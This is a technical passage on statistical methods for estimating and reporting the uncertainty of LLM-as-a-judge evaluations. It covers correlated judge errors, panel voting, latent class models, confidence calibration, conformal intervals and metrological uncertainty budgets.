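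This multiplication assumes that the cheap judge's disagreements with the strong judge do not depend on whether the answer is actually good. For example, among the answers that the strong judge passes, the cheap judge must fail good and bad ones equally often. The assumption would hold if the cheap judge saw only the strong judge's verdicts and sometimes copied them wrongly, but it reads the answers itself, so it may catch some of the strong judge's mistakes or be especially likely to repeat them. Weights don't have this problem, because the error in comparing two weights does not depend on whether the reference weight is slightly too heavy.

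### Why agreement does not reveal accuracy

Suppose two judges, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, grade 100 good and 100 bad answers. The first judge passes 90 good answers and 10 bad ones. If the judges' errors are independent within the good answers and within the bad ones, the second judge passes 81 of those 90 and 1 of those 10, or 82 of the 100 answers that the first judge passed. It also fails 82 of the 100 that the first judge failed. An evaluator who used the first judge as the reference would therefore calculate a *J* of 0.64 for the second. If the judges made their mistakes on exactly the same answers, the evaluator would calculate a *J* of 1.

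| Correlation between the judges' errors | Agreement | *J* of the second judge, scored against the first | Its real *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 82% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.44 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Knowing the first judge's accuracy does not solve the problem. If the first judge has a known sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and the second judge agrees with it on 82 answers in each group of 100, the second judge's real *J* could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.84. It is 0.44 if the second judge repeats all 20 of the first judge's mistakes and 0.84 if it repeats none. The multiplication rule would give 0.51.

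The apparent *J* also changes with the share of good answers. If only 10% of answers are good, the two judges with independent errors have an apparent *J* of 0.39 relative to each other. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows in simulations that *J* depends on prevalence when the reference is imperfect. He also considers a classifier no better than a coin toss and a reference that is wrong on 30% of items. If the classifier is also wrong on all of those items, and half of all items are positive, it appears to have a *J* of 0.60.

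Medical statisticians have a correction for imperfect references. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) test it in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*. The correction recovers a new test's sensitivity and specificity from those of the reference, provided that the two tests' errors are independent given the truth. It gives the correct sensitivity of 0.90 for the judges with independent errors, but 1.125 for the judges with identical errors. Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so the evaluator can at least tell that something is wrong.

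Partly overlapping errors may give no such warning. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example in which a test that really detects 80% of cases is scored against a reference that misses half of all cases but never gives a false alarm. The test appears to detect 80% of cases if the errors are independent, and 96% if the two tests' results correlate at 0.4 among patients with the disease.

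Developers can avoid these assumptions by having the cheap judge grade the same human-labelled answers used to calibrate the strong one, as they would when replacing a judge. Laboratories use intermediate weights partly to spare their best ones from wear, but labels can be reused without becoming less reliable unless they leak into training data.

The strong judge is still useful if the developer uses it to estimate the pass rate instead of the cheap judge's error rates. Suppose the cheap judge passes 58% of 10,000 answers. On a random 500 of them, it passes 57% and the strong judge passes 61%. Prediction-powered inference then estimates that the strong judge would pass 62% of all 10,000. Correcting this for the strong judge's own sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 gives 65%. The calculation requires no assumption about shared mistakes, because the cheap judge only helps to predict the strong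 judge's pass rate, but it does require human labels to measure the strong judge's sensitivity and specificity. The experiments by Landesberg and Narayan covered only the step between the two judges, with GPT-5 as the strong judge.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Agreement between models is more misleading when their errors overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

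Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because when they made the same mistake as the judge, it was marked correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they lost marks whenever they were right and the judge was wrong.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the overlap in verdicts. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which answer was better in 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56. At that correlation, the second judge in the example above would appear to have a *J* of 0.84. Five small open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.20.

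Some of the overlap among the accurate judges may come from wrong labels, because a wrong label makes every judge that is right look mistaken. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges with independent errors and a measured accuracy of 92% would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected their estimate, but they tested this on ten weaker judges, for which label errors matter less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also notes that models supplied some of RewardBench 2's labels.

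*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) reports a similar overlap in a check against human labels. DeepSeek agreed with a human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. If their errors were independent, the two judges would have agreed with each other on 83% of verdicts, but they agreed on 91.6%. These figures imply that both judges differed from the human on about 5% of verdicts, when independent errors would have produced less than 1%. One person supplied all the human labels, so some of the 5% may be that person's mistakes. The researchers also regraded everything with the second judge and reached the same conclusions. This protects against the quirks of one judge, but not against mistakes that both make.

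Judges can also share a bias about what a word means. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), three judges rated 2,500 responses from 25 models, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The judges' average verbosity rating for each model correlated at .87 with the length of its responses, compared with .44 for people's ratings.

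Part of this gap is noise, because each model's human score was based on only about 37 ratings. Contreras estimates the reliability of these scores at .31, and the usual correction for unreliability raises the human correlation from .44 to about .79 (.44/√.31). People may therefore respond to length almost as strongly as the judges do. But if three judges all mistake length for verbosity, that shared error will make them agree, so measuring their agreement cannot reveal the bias.

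The same experiment suggests that agreement between models can be misleading even when length is not the cause. The models also described their own behaviour in a questionnaire. Their self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's, and controlling for length and formatting did not remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (*p* = .04), without correction for the other comparisons.

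### Panels of judges

Evaluators often use several judges and take a majority vote, hoping that the judges' errors will cancel. If *n* judges have the same error rate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, their average error has the same variance as that of

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

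The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were all wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent errors, that figure would have been about 0.02%. The reference was the majority label from 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these shared mistakes reflect disputes about the label. That explains only part of the overlap, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

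Asking the same judge several times helps even less. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models on LLMBar. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes give as much information as 1.04 independent votes, which explains why majority voting barely improved the Qwen3 judges. For MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71.

Using models from different companies may not help much either. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger difference, with 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than each of its members. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on the others, but an evaluator needs labels to find out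 which judge is best.

The effective number of judges measures how much their errors overlap, not how accurate their majority is. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones that shared few of the leading models' mistakes. This panel counted as 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI counted as only 1.4, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time.

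Shared errors also make the usual error bars too small if evaluators count votes instead of items. Ten judges that each compare the same 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes on only 100 items. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench 2. They found a significant difference in 79% of the sets when they treated all the votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. In mathematics and instruction following, the choice changed at most 2% of results.

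A panel can still be a good instrument if the evaluator treats its members and voting rule as a single judge configuration and calibrates the final verdict against human labels. Shared mistakes then lower the panel's measured *J* but do not invalidate the calibration. Even weak judges can add information when human labels are available. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that on four benchmarks with at least 30 calibration labels, combining all the judges generally gave better probability estimates than keeping only the most accurate ones.

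### Estimating accuracy without a reference

Latent class models could estimate judges' error rates without human labels. They treat the true label as a hidden variable and infer it from the pattern of verdicts. Epidemiologists developed one kind for diseases that no test detects perfectly. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests by applying both to two populations.

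For judges, the populations could be two systems' answers. There are six unknowns: each system's true pass rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The two judges can give four combinations of verdicts on an answer, and the shares of these combinations provide three independent numbers per system, or six in total. For example, if the judges' sensitivities are *q*₁ and *r*₁, their specificities are *q*₀ and *r*₀, and a system's true pass rate is θ, both judges should pass a share

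θ*q*₁*r*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)(1 − *r*₀)

of its answers. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions behind such equations. The true rates must differ between the populations, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors must be independent given the truth. According to the counting rule in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, *R* tests need at least *R*/(2^(*R*−1) − 1) populations, so with three judges one system is enough. An evaluator with only two judges and one system could split its answers into groups, much as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) does with a classifier's scores.

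Dawid and Skene published a similar method for groups of raters in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority votes, and estimates each rater's error rates from them. It then uses the error rates to weight the votes, which gives better guesses at the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. For ratings, it estimates a full confusion matrix for each judge. *AGORA* (2026) points out that the model is wrong if quality varies continuously instead of falling into classes.

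With three judges, a simplified case shows how agreement can appear to reveal accuracy. Suppose each judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, and let *A*₁₂ be twice the agreement rate between judges 1 and 2, minus one. If errors are independent, *A*₁₂ = *J*₁*J*₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so

*J*₁² = *A*₁₂*A*₁₃/*A*₂₃.

If every pair agrees on 82% of answers, each *A* is 0.64 and each *J* is 0.80, the correct value for the judges in the earlier example.

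Now suppose judges 1 and 2 make identical mistakes, while judge 3 makes mistakes independently of them. All three still have a true *J* of 0.80. But *A*₁₂ is now 1, so the formula gives judges 1 and 2 a perfect *J* of 1 and underrates judge 3 at 0.64. This wrong solution reproduces the pattern of verdicts exactly, so a test of the model's fit would not reveal the error. In Kohli's test, the labels from Dawid and Skene's method were right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

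The method also cannot determine from the verdicts which of the two hidden classes is "correct", because swapping the labels fits the verdicts equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes choosing the labels by agreement with the majority vote, which assumes that the majority is usually right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated verdicts from one judge, instead assumes that the judge's *J* is above zero.

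Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without any assumption about how errors are related, verdicts alone cannot narrow down the true pass rate. The pattern of verdicts might be the same for good and bad answers, in which case any true pass rate from 0% to 100% fits the data. Assuming that good answers get at least as many passes as bad ones does not help, because the two patterns could still be the same.

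Human labels can be used to set limits on the true pass rate, however much the panel members' mistakes overlap. If the labels show that the panel's final verdict has a sensitivity of at least *a* and a specificity of at least *b*, and the panel passes a share *p* of the answers, the true pass rate must lie between (*p* + *b* − 1)/*b* and *p*/*a*. For example, if the panel passes 70% of the answers, with a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and a specificity of at least 0.80, the true pass rate is between 62.5% and 77.8%.

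An evaluator who only wants to rank systems needs to know less. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies when judges' scores are enough to rank systems by drawing judges and systems as points on a simplex, the geometric figure formed by all possible score distributions. For pass or fail scores, the simplex is a line segment, and a higher raw pass rate always means a higher true one if the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system. The evaluator then learns which system is better, but not how good either is. These conditions can easily fail, as they did in Fiedler's biology test. Even if judges treat their own answers differently, two judges and four systems are enough to recover the ranking, provided the judges are otherwise consistent.

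With three or more levels, even a consistent judge may not reveal the order. Suppose a judge rates 100 answers from each of two systems:

| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2.00 |
| System B | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |

If the judge gives a 2 to a third of the answers that deserve a 3 and makes no other mistakes, A's true mean is 2.15 and B's is 2.10. If it instead gives a 2 to a third of the answers that deserve a 1, A's true mean is 1.85 and B's is 1.90. Both explanations fit the ratings perfectly, but A ranks higher under the first and B under the second, and more answers would not help to choose between them.

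Vossler and colleagues therefore vary their assumptions about the judges and check whether the ranking changes. When they let error rates differ more between systems, the rankings stayed almost the same for three of five benchmarks but changed more for MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Including uncertainty about the judges also made the 95% intervals for each system's rank more reliable. On GPQA, a set of science questions, these intervals contained the true rank for 89% of systems, compared with 56% for intervals that covered only sampling error. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 74% and 37%, although the "true" scores there came from a model that had seen reference solutions.

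When two judges give opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on an answer with a clear label, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 18% of such answers, their error rates add up to at least 18%, so at least one judge is wrong on 9% or more of them. Agreement does not prove that the judges are right, because both may be wrong.

To find such shared mistakes, people also have to label cases where the judges agree. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, the human labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements.

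## Stating the uncertainty of a single verdict

A corrected pass rate has a standard uncertainty, but a single verdict of "harmful" cannot have one. A standard uncertainty is a standard deviation, which describes how far values spread around their mean, and the categories "harmful" and "harmless" have no mean and no distance between them. Single verdicts still need some statement of uncertainty, for example when a company blocks an answer because of one verdict or has to choose which verdicts a person should check.

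### Probabilities in place of a standard deviation

Bilson and colleagues, most of whom work at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national metrology institute, base their framework on how metrologists treat a quantity. A probability density describes everything a laboratory knows about a mass, and its standard deviation summarises the uncertainty. A nominal property, whose value is a class, has a probability for each class instead of a density, so the summary of uncertainty has to be calculated from those probabilities.

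Suppose a judge sorts replies to patients into three classes. For one reply, it gives "harmless" a probability of 0.7, "dangerous advice" 0.2 and "insulting" 0.1. The verdict is "harmless", and the simplest summary is its probability, 0.7. Bilson and colleagues call this the confidence and distinguish it from an uncertainty, which should be 0 when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The table gives three of the statistics that meet this condition, scaled to run from 0 to 1, where *K* is the number of classes.

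| Statistic | Formula | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *K* | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Variation ratio | 1 − (*K p*_max − 1)/(*K* − 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Coefficient of nominal variation | 1 − √[(*K* Σ *p*² − 1)/(*K* − 1)] | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The variation ratio uses only the most likely class, so it doesn't change when the judge rules out "insulting", while the other two statistics fall. Entropy is also generally higher than the others. For two classes with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, it is 0.81, while the other two are both 0.50. An uncertainty of 0.7 therefore means little unless the reader knows which statistic it is.

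Later calculations need the full set of probabilities. If a result has mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ when the true class is *k*, then

mean = Σ *p*ₖμₖ

variance = Σ *p*ₖσₖ² + Σ *p*ₖ(μₖ − mean)².

Suppose a clinic is estimating how long a reply will take to handle. Harmless replies take 2 minutes on average, dangerous ones 20 and insulting ones 10, with standard deviations of 1, 5 and 3 minutes. For the reply above, the expected time is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 minutes. The variance is 6.6 within classes plus 51.8 between them, which gives a standard deviation of 7.6 minutes. Most of the variance therefore comes from not knowing the class. A planner who saw only the verdict "harmless" would have expected 2 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1 minute.

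### Five sources of uncertainty

The calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in a trained classifier's prediction, and someone using a judge through a company's hosted service can assess only some of them.

| Source | What it means for a judge | Can the user of a closed judge assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learned from texts and labels with errors | No |
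| Class assignment | The input does not settle which class is right | Yes, by having people label the same input |
| Choice of model | Another kind of model might give another verdict | Partly, by trying other judges |
| Model parameters | Training might have ended with different weights | No |
| New input | The text to be graded contains errors, as in a faulty transcript | Yes, by varying the input |

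One of Bilson and colleagues' case studies uses a network that detects irregular heartbeats. They assess its parameters by setting random weights to zero and recording how the probabilities change. This requires access to the weights. A user with labelled answers can measure the combined effect of all five sources on a closed judge's error rates, but cannot separate their individual effects.

Full access doesn't guarantee good probabilities either. In another case study, a model that explicitly represents four of the five sources classified land cover from satellite images. It misclassified 1.2% of pixels from the year it was trained on and 5.7% from the following year. The score for its probabilities worsened from 0.08 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than using each class's overall share as its probability.

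### Token probabilities

Bilson and colleagues assume a classifier that returns probabilities, whereas a judge returns text. The closest equivalent is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token when it writes the verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.16 and "No" 0.19, the result is 0.76/0.95, or 0.80.

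Many users cannot see token probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic did not provide them for any version of Claude, and that they were unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models when reasoning was on. Even where they are available, they may give almost no information about a verdict's uncertainty. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote its analysis and verdict in a structured format, at least 99.4% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999.

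*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives the likely reason. When a judge reasons first, the reasoning settles the verdict, and the verdict token only copies it. If a judge's reasoning would end in "harmful" eight times out of ten, the judge's overall probability of saying "harmful" is 0.8, but the token may have a probability of 0.999 every time. Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to get around this by making the judge argue for each possible verdict in turn and checking whether one verdict stayed likely whatever the argument. This takes 30 calls for a five-point rating.

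Qi and colleagues also tested whether right verdicts had higher probabilities than wrong ones. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was between 0.37 and 0.52 for GPT-4.1-mini on three public benchmarks. It was between 0.32 and 0.49 for three Qwen3.5 models, so those models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. But GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.995 on a recruitment company's own checks, so their usefulness depends heavily on the task. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* reports AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.72 for the majority votes of panels on five benchmarks.

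A high AUROC would not make the confidence scores usable as probabilities. If every right verdict had a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the AUROC would be perfect, but the wrong verdicts would look almost certain.

### Stated confidence

A user can ask any judge to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The same model generates this rating as text, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities may match its accuracy when its stated confidence does not, or the reverse.

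Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested stated confidence on a task where the true probabilities were known exactly. A GPT-5.6 judge read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and predicted how often each side would come up. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares, and ranges from 0 to 2.

| What the description revealed | Average error | Average stated confidence |
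|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 91 |
| That the die was weighted | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| The direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59 |
| Almost everything | 0.007 | 15 |

The 91 is partly understandable, because people assume dice are fair unless told otherwise. The 15 is harder to justify, because the judge was almost exactly right. Lail then had the judge predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Its errors were about three times as large as the chance variation between two groups of 50 labels, but its confidence averaged above 90.

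Older models show similar gaps. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy for GPT-4o on three fact-checking datasets of 20 to 40 percentage points for stated confidence and 22 to 41 for token probabilities. The gap was somewhat smaller, at 17 to 30 points, when confidence was measured by the consistency of the model's judgments under different assumptions. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports gaps of 39 to 47 points for GPT-4o.

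An evaluator with human labels can correct a judge's stated confidence by fitting a curve that maps it to the observed share of correct verdicts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a curve fitted on one task works on another, using thirteen judges and eight tasks. A curve from another task did harm in 34% of cases, while a simpler curve fitted to 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. They also prove that no method can guarantee correct probabilities on a new task from unlabelled answers alone unless it assumes something about how the tasks are related.

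Even when a judge's probabilities are correct, they may not show which kind of doubt is present. An even split between "harmful" and "harmless" may mean that people are likely to disagree, or that the judge has too little information to predict their labels. More labels reduce only the second kind of doubt. Lail separates the two by treating the judge's prediction as equivalent to a certain number of human labels, about five for the sentence pairs. Suppose the prediction for the patient reply is equivalent to five labels, and five people then label it, two choosing "harmless" and three "dangerous advice". The combined probabilities are (3.5 + 2)/10 = 0.55 for "harmless", (1 + 3)/10 = 0.40 for "dangerous advice" and 0.5/10 = 0.05 for the remaining label. They are now based on the equivalent of ten labels, a number that entropy does not measure.

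When Lail used this model to choose which sentence pairs people should label next, the labels removed 83% more error than labels for pairs chosen by entropy. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well, so the data don't show that the model identified the items the judge handled poorly.

### Why ten identical verdicts do not bound the error

Running the judge several times captures the randomness in its output, including different lines of reasoning. Recent judges are consistent across runs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in all eight runs on 91.1% of 774 items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that less stable judges needed an average of 11 runs for the majority verdict to match their own 50-run majority with 95% probability.

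If a judge returns "harmful" in all ten repeated runs on the same item, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would do so at least 74% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Repeating the runs limits how often the verdict could be expected to change, but it doesn't measure how often the verdict is wrong.

Suppose that out of 100 texts, a judge gets 85 right on every run, gets 5 wrong on every run, and is equally likely to be right or wrong on the other 10. A single run gives 10 wrong verdicts on average. If the evaluator runs the judge ten times and keeps only the texts with ten identical verdicts, almost all of the 10 uncertain texts are removed, and 5 of the remaining 90 verdicts are wrong. More runs would not lower that 5.6% error rate. Another judge might get 45 texts right and 45 wrong on every run, with the other 10 again left to chance. It would agree with itself just as often,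 but half of its unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found a similar pattern when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were answering finance questions rather than grading answers. They reworded or translated each question, reordered its options or changed it in other ways, and measured how consistent the answers were. Their counts imply that highly consistent answers were wrong 6% of the time and the others 34%, so consistency helped predict whether an answer was correct. But so many answers were highly consistent that they included 60% of all the errors. In 78% of these highly consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

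Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same problem in grading. Llama-3-8B scored 300 answers out of 100 in each of three runs, and the score stayed the same for 97.3% of them. But its scores correlated with the average of nine people's at only 0.275 and were 23 points too high on average. Llama-3-8B is a small, old model, so the size of its error is weak evidence about current judges. Asking different judges gives more information than repeating one, though Hossain and colleagues estimate that their main set of ten was equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

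Human labels limit the error, and they provide a probability even when the judge reports none. With the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80 from the earlier examples, a "pass" is right 92% of the time if 71% of the answers are good, but only 66% of the time if 30% are. A "pass" is therefore less reliable for a worse system. This method gives every "pass" for a given system the same probability, so it cannot show which ones a person should check.

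### Ranges with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction uses labelled answers to give each new answer its own interval. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ratings from 1 to 5. In the simplest version, the evaluator predicts the human score for each of *n* labelled answers from the judge's output, then sorts the absolute differences between predicted and actual scores from smallest to largest. The half-width of the interval is the difference at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number, where α is the accepted share of intervals that miss the human score.

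With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the half-width of the interval is the 90th smallest absolute difference between the predicted and human scores. If that difference is 0.8, a new answer with a predicted score of 3.5 gets an interval from 2.7 to 4.3, which contains the ratings 3 and 4. The interval has a 90% to 91% chance of containing the human score if the labelled and new answers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

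When the verdict is a class, the method gives a set of classes. If the true class had a probability of at least 0.15 for nine tenths of the labelled replies, the evaluator lists every class with a probability of about 0.15 or more. For the patient reply, the set would be "harmless" and "dangerous advice". The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are incorrect, but poor probabilities produce larger sets.

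The guarantee holds on average across answers. If 90 easy answers have 95% coverage and 10 hard ones have 45%, overall coverage is 90%. The guarantee can fail when the judge grades a new system, because the new answers are then no longer exchangeable with the labelled ones.

The intervals are often too wide to be useful. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one method that reached 90% coverage gave average widths of 1.15 points for a summary's consistency with its article and 2.87 for its coherence. On four reasoning datasets, the widths were 3.0 to 3.8 points on a scale that spans only 4 points. Another method gave widths of 1.4 to 2.5 points on those datasets, but its intervals contained the human score only 69% to 79% of the time. Sheng and colleagues split each dataset at random, so a change in the answers cannot explain the shortfall. The cause is probably how that method was implemented.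 Liu (2026) combined intervals from three judges in *Robust Conformal Consensus* and found the same trade-off between width and coverage.

A judge may also withhold uncertain verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set a threshold on an uncertainty score so that, with a chosen level of confidence, the error rate among the verdicts given stays below a chosen limit. Above the threshold, the judge searches the web for evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the case to a person. The limit again applies to each verdict only as an average over similar cases.

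### The disputed definition of uncertainty

Metrologists have not agreed which of these numbers should express the uncertainty of a class, and they also disagree about how to define measurement uncertainty. In July 2025, JCGM held a webinar on redefining it as remaining doubt about the measurand instead of a spread of values. Roughly 450 of the 900 or so attendees responded to a poll, and two thirds of them favoured the new wording. Half of the respondents said they needed more justification to form an opinion, so the support was less firm than it looks. The chair had said beforehand that the poll was not a formal vote.

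The working group responsible for the vocabulary worried about replacing a mathematical definition with a verbal one. Many of its members also felt the webinar had not presented all sides evenly, and they published their concerns in *Metrologia*. The group then kept the old wording. The entry on examination uncertainty, which had been on hold until this decision, also kept its clinical definition.

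The proposed wording, which defines uncertainty as doubt, would have suited verdicts better than a definition based on a spread of values, because it makes as much sense to doubt a class as a mass. But it would not have settled whether the uncertainty of the "harmless" verdict is 0.73, 0.45 or 0.44.

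## Building the uncertainty budget

Metrologists calculate the uncertainty of a result, such as a pass rate, using an uncertainty budget, a table of everything that contributes to that uncertainty. EA (2022), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, recommends that the table list each input's value, its standard uncertainty, how much the result changes when the input changes, and the input's contribution to the total uncertainty. Readers can then see which component is largest and recalculate the total if a component looks wrong.

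EA's list of typical sources of uncertainty includes an incompletely defined measurand, a sample that does not represent it, inexact reference standards, and approximations in the method. Each has a counterpart in a judged pass rate.

| Source | Why the result could be different | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | Other questions would give another pass rate | √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or resampling the questions |
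| Finite calibration data | Sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of labels | From the number of good and bad labelled answers |
| Prompt and rubric wording | Equivalent instructions can produce different verdicts | Grade the same answers with several wordings |
| Choice of judge | Another model may be stricter or more lenient | Calibrate the judge in use, or compare several |
| Reference labels | Some labels are mistaken | Have experts relabel a random sample |
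| Definition | Competent readers understand "correct" or "harmful" differently | Recalculate the pass rate under each reasonable reading |
| Transfer to a new system | The judge's error rates may differ on its answers | Label some of them, or set limits from earlier systems |

The formula in the first row assumes that the items are independent. If several questions share a source text, an evaluator should resample whole groups of questions instead.

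### Repeated runs, wording and choice of judge

Rerunning the judge on the same items is the easiest of these tests, but it usually measures one of the smallest components of uncertainty. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times at temperature zero in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

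Mean scores differed much more between judges than between repeated runs of one judge. When GPT-4o mini scored how faithful an answer was to its source, the score for a single item varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.043. For the mean of 200 independent items, the standard deviation is 0.043/√200, or about 0.003. On another set of 200 items, Mistral-Large-3's mean score was 0.075 higher than GPT-4o mini's, a difference about 25 times as large as that standard deviation. An error bar based on repeated runs of one judge would not include this difference.

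Rewording a prompt also tends to change a judge's results more than rerunning the same prompt does. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools, changing the temperature moved a judge's agreement with the reference by at most 0.6 percentage points, while minor changes in wording could move it by 1 to 5 points. In a small test from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, switching to an equivalent prompt reversed the judge's majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

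The wording of a judge's prompt can change the pass rate even when it barely affects accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to very difficult questions. The judges were given the correct answers and were right 96.5% of the time on average. A detailed prompt hardly changed this accuracy, but it reduced the share of errors in which a judge passed a wrong answer from 81% to 52%.

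If the error rate is 3.5%, a judge with the short prompt wrongly passes 2.8% of answers and wrongly fails 0.7%, so its pass rate is about 2 points too high. With the detailed prompt, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The true error rates may be higher, because most reference labels came from agreement among the judges.

### Combining the components

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) sets out the general rules for combining uncertainties, and EA follows them. If a result *y* depends on inputs *x*₁ to *x*_N, the law of propagation is

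*u*²(*y*) = Σ *c*ᵢ² *u*²(*x*ᵢ) + 2 Σ *c*ᵢ*c*ₖ *u*(*x*ᵢ)*u*(*x*ₖ) *r*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ₖ),

where the second sum covers each pair of inputs once. The sensitivity coefficient *c*ᵢ is the change in the result per unit change in *x*ᵢ, and *r* is the correlation between the errors in two inputs. If all the correlations are zero, only the first sum remains, which is the root-sum-of-squares rule.

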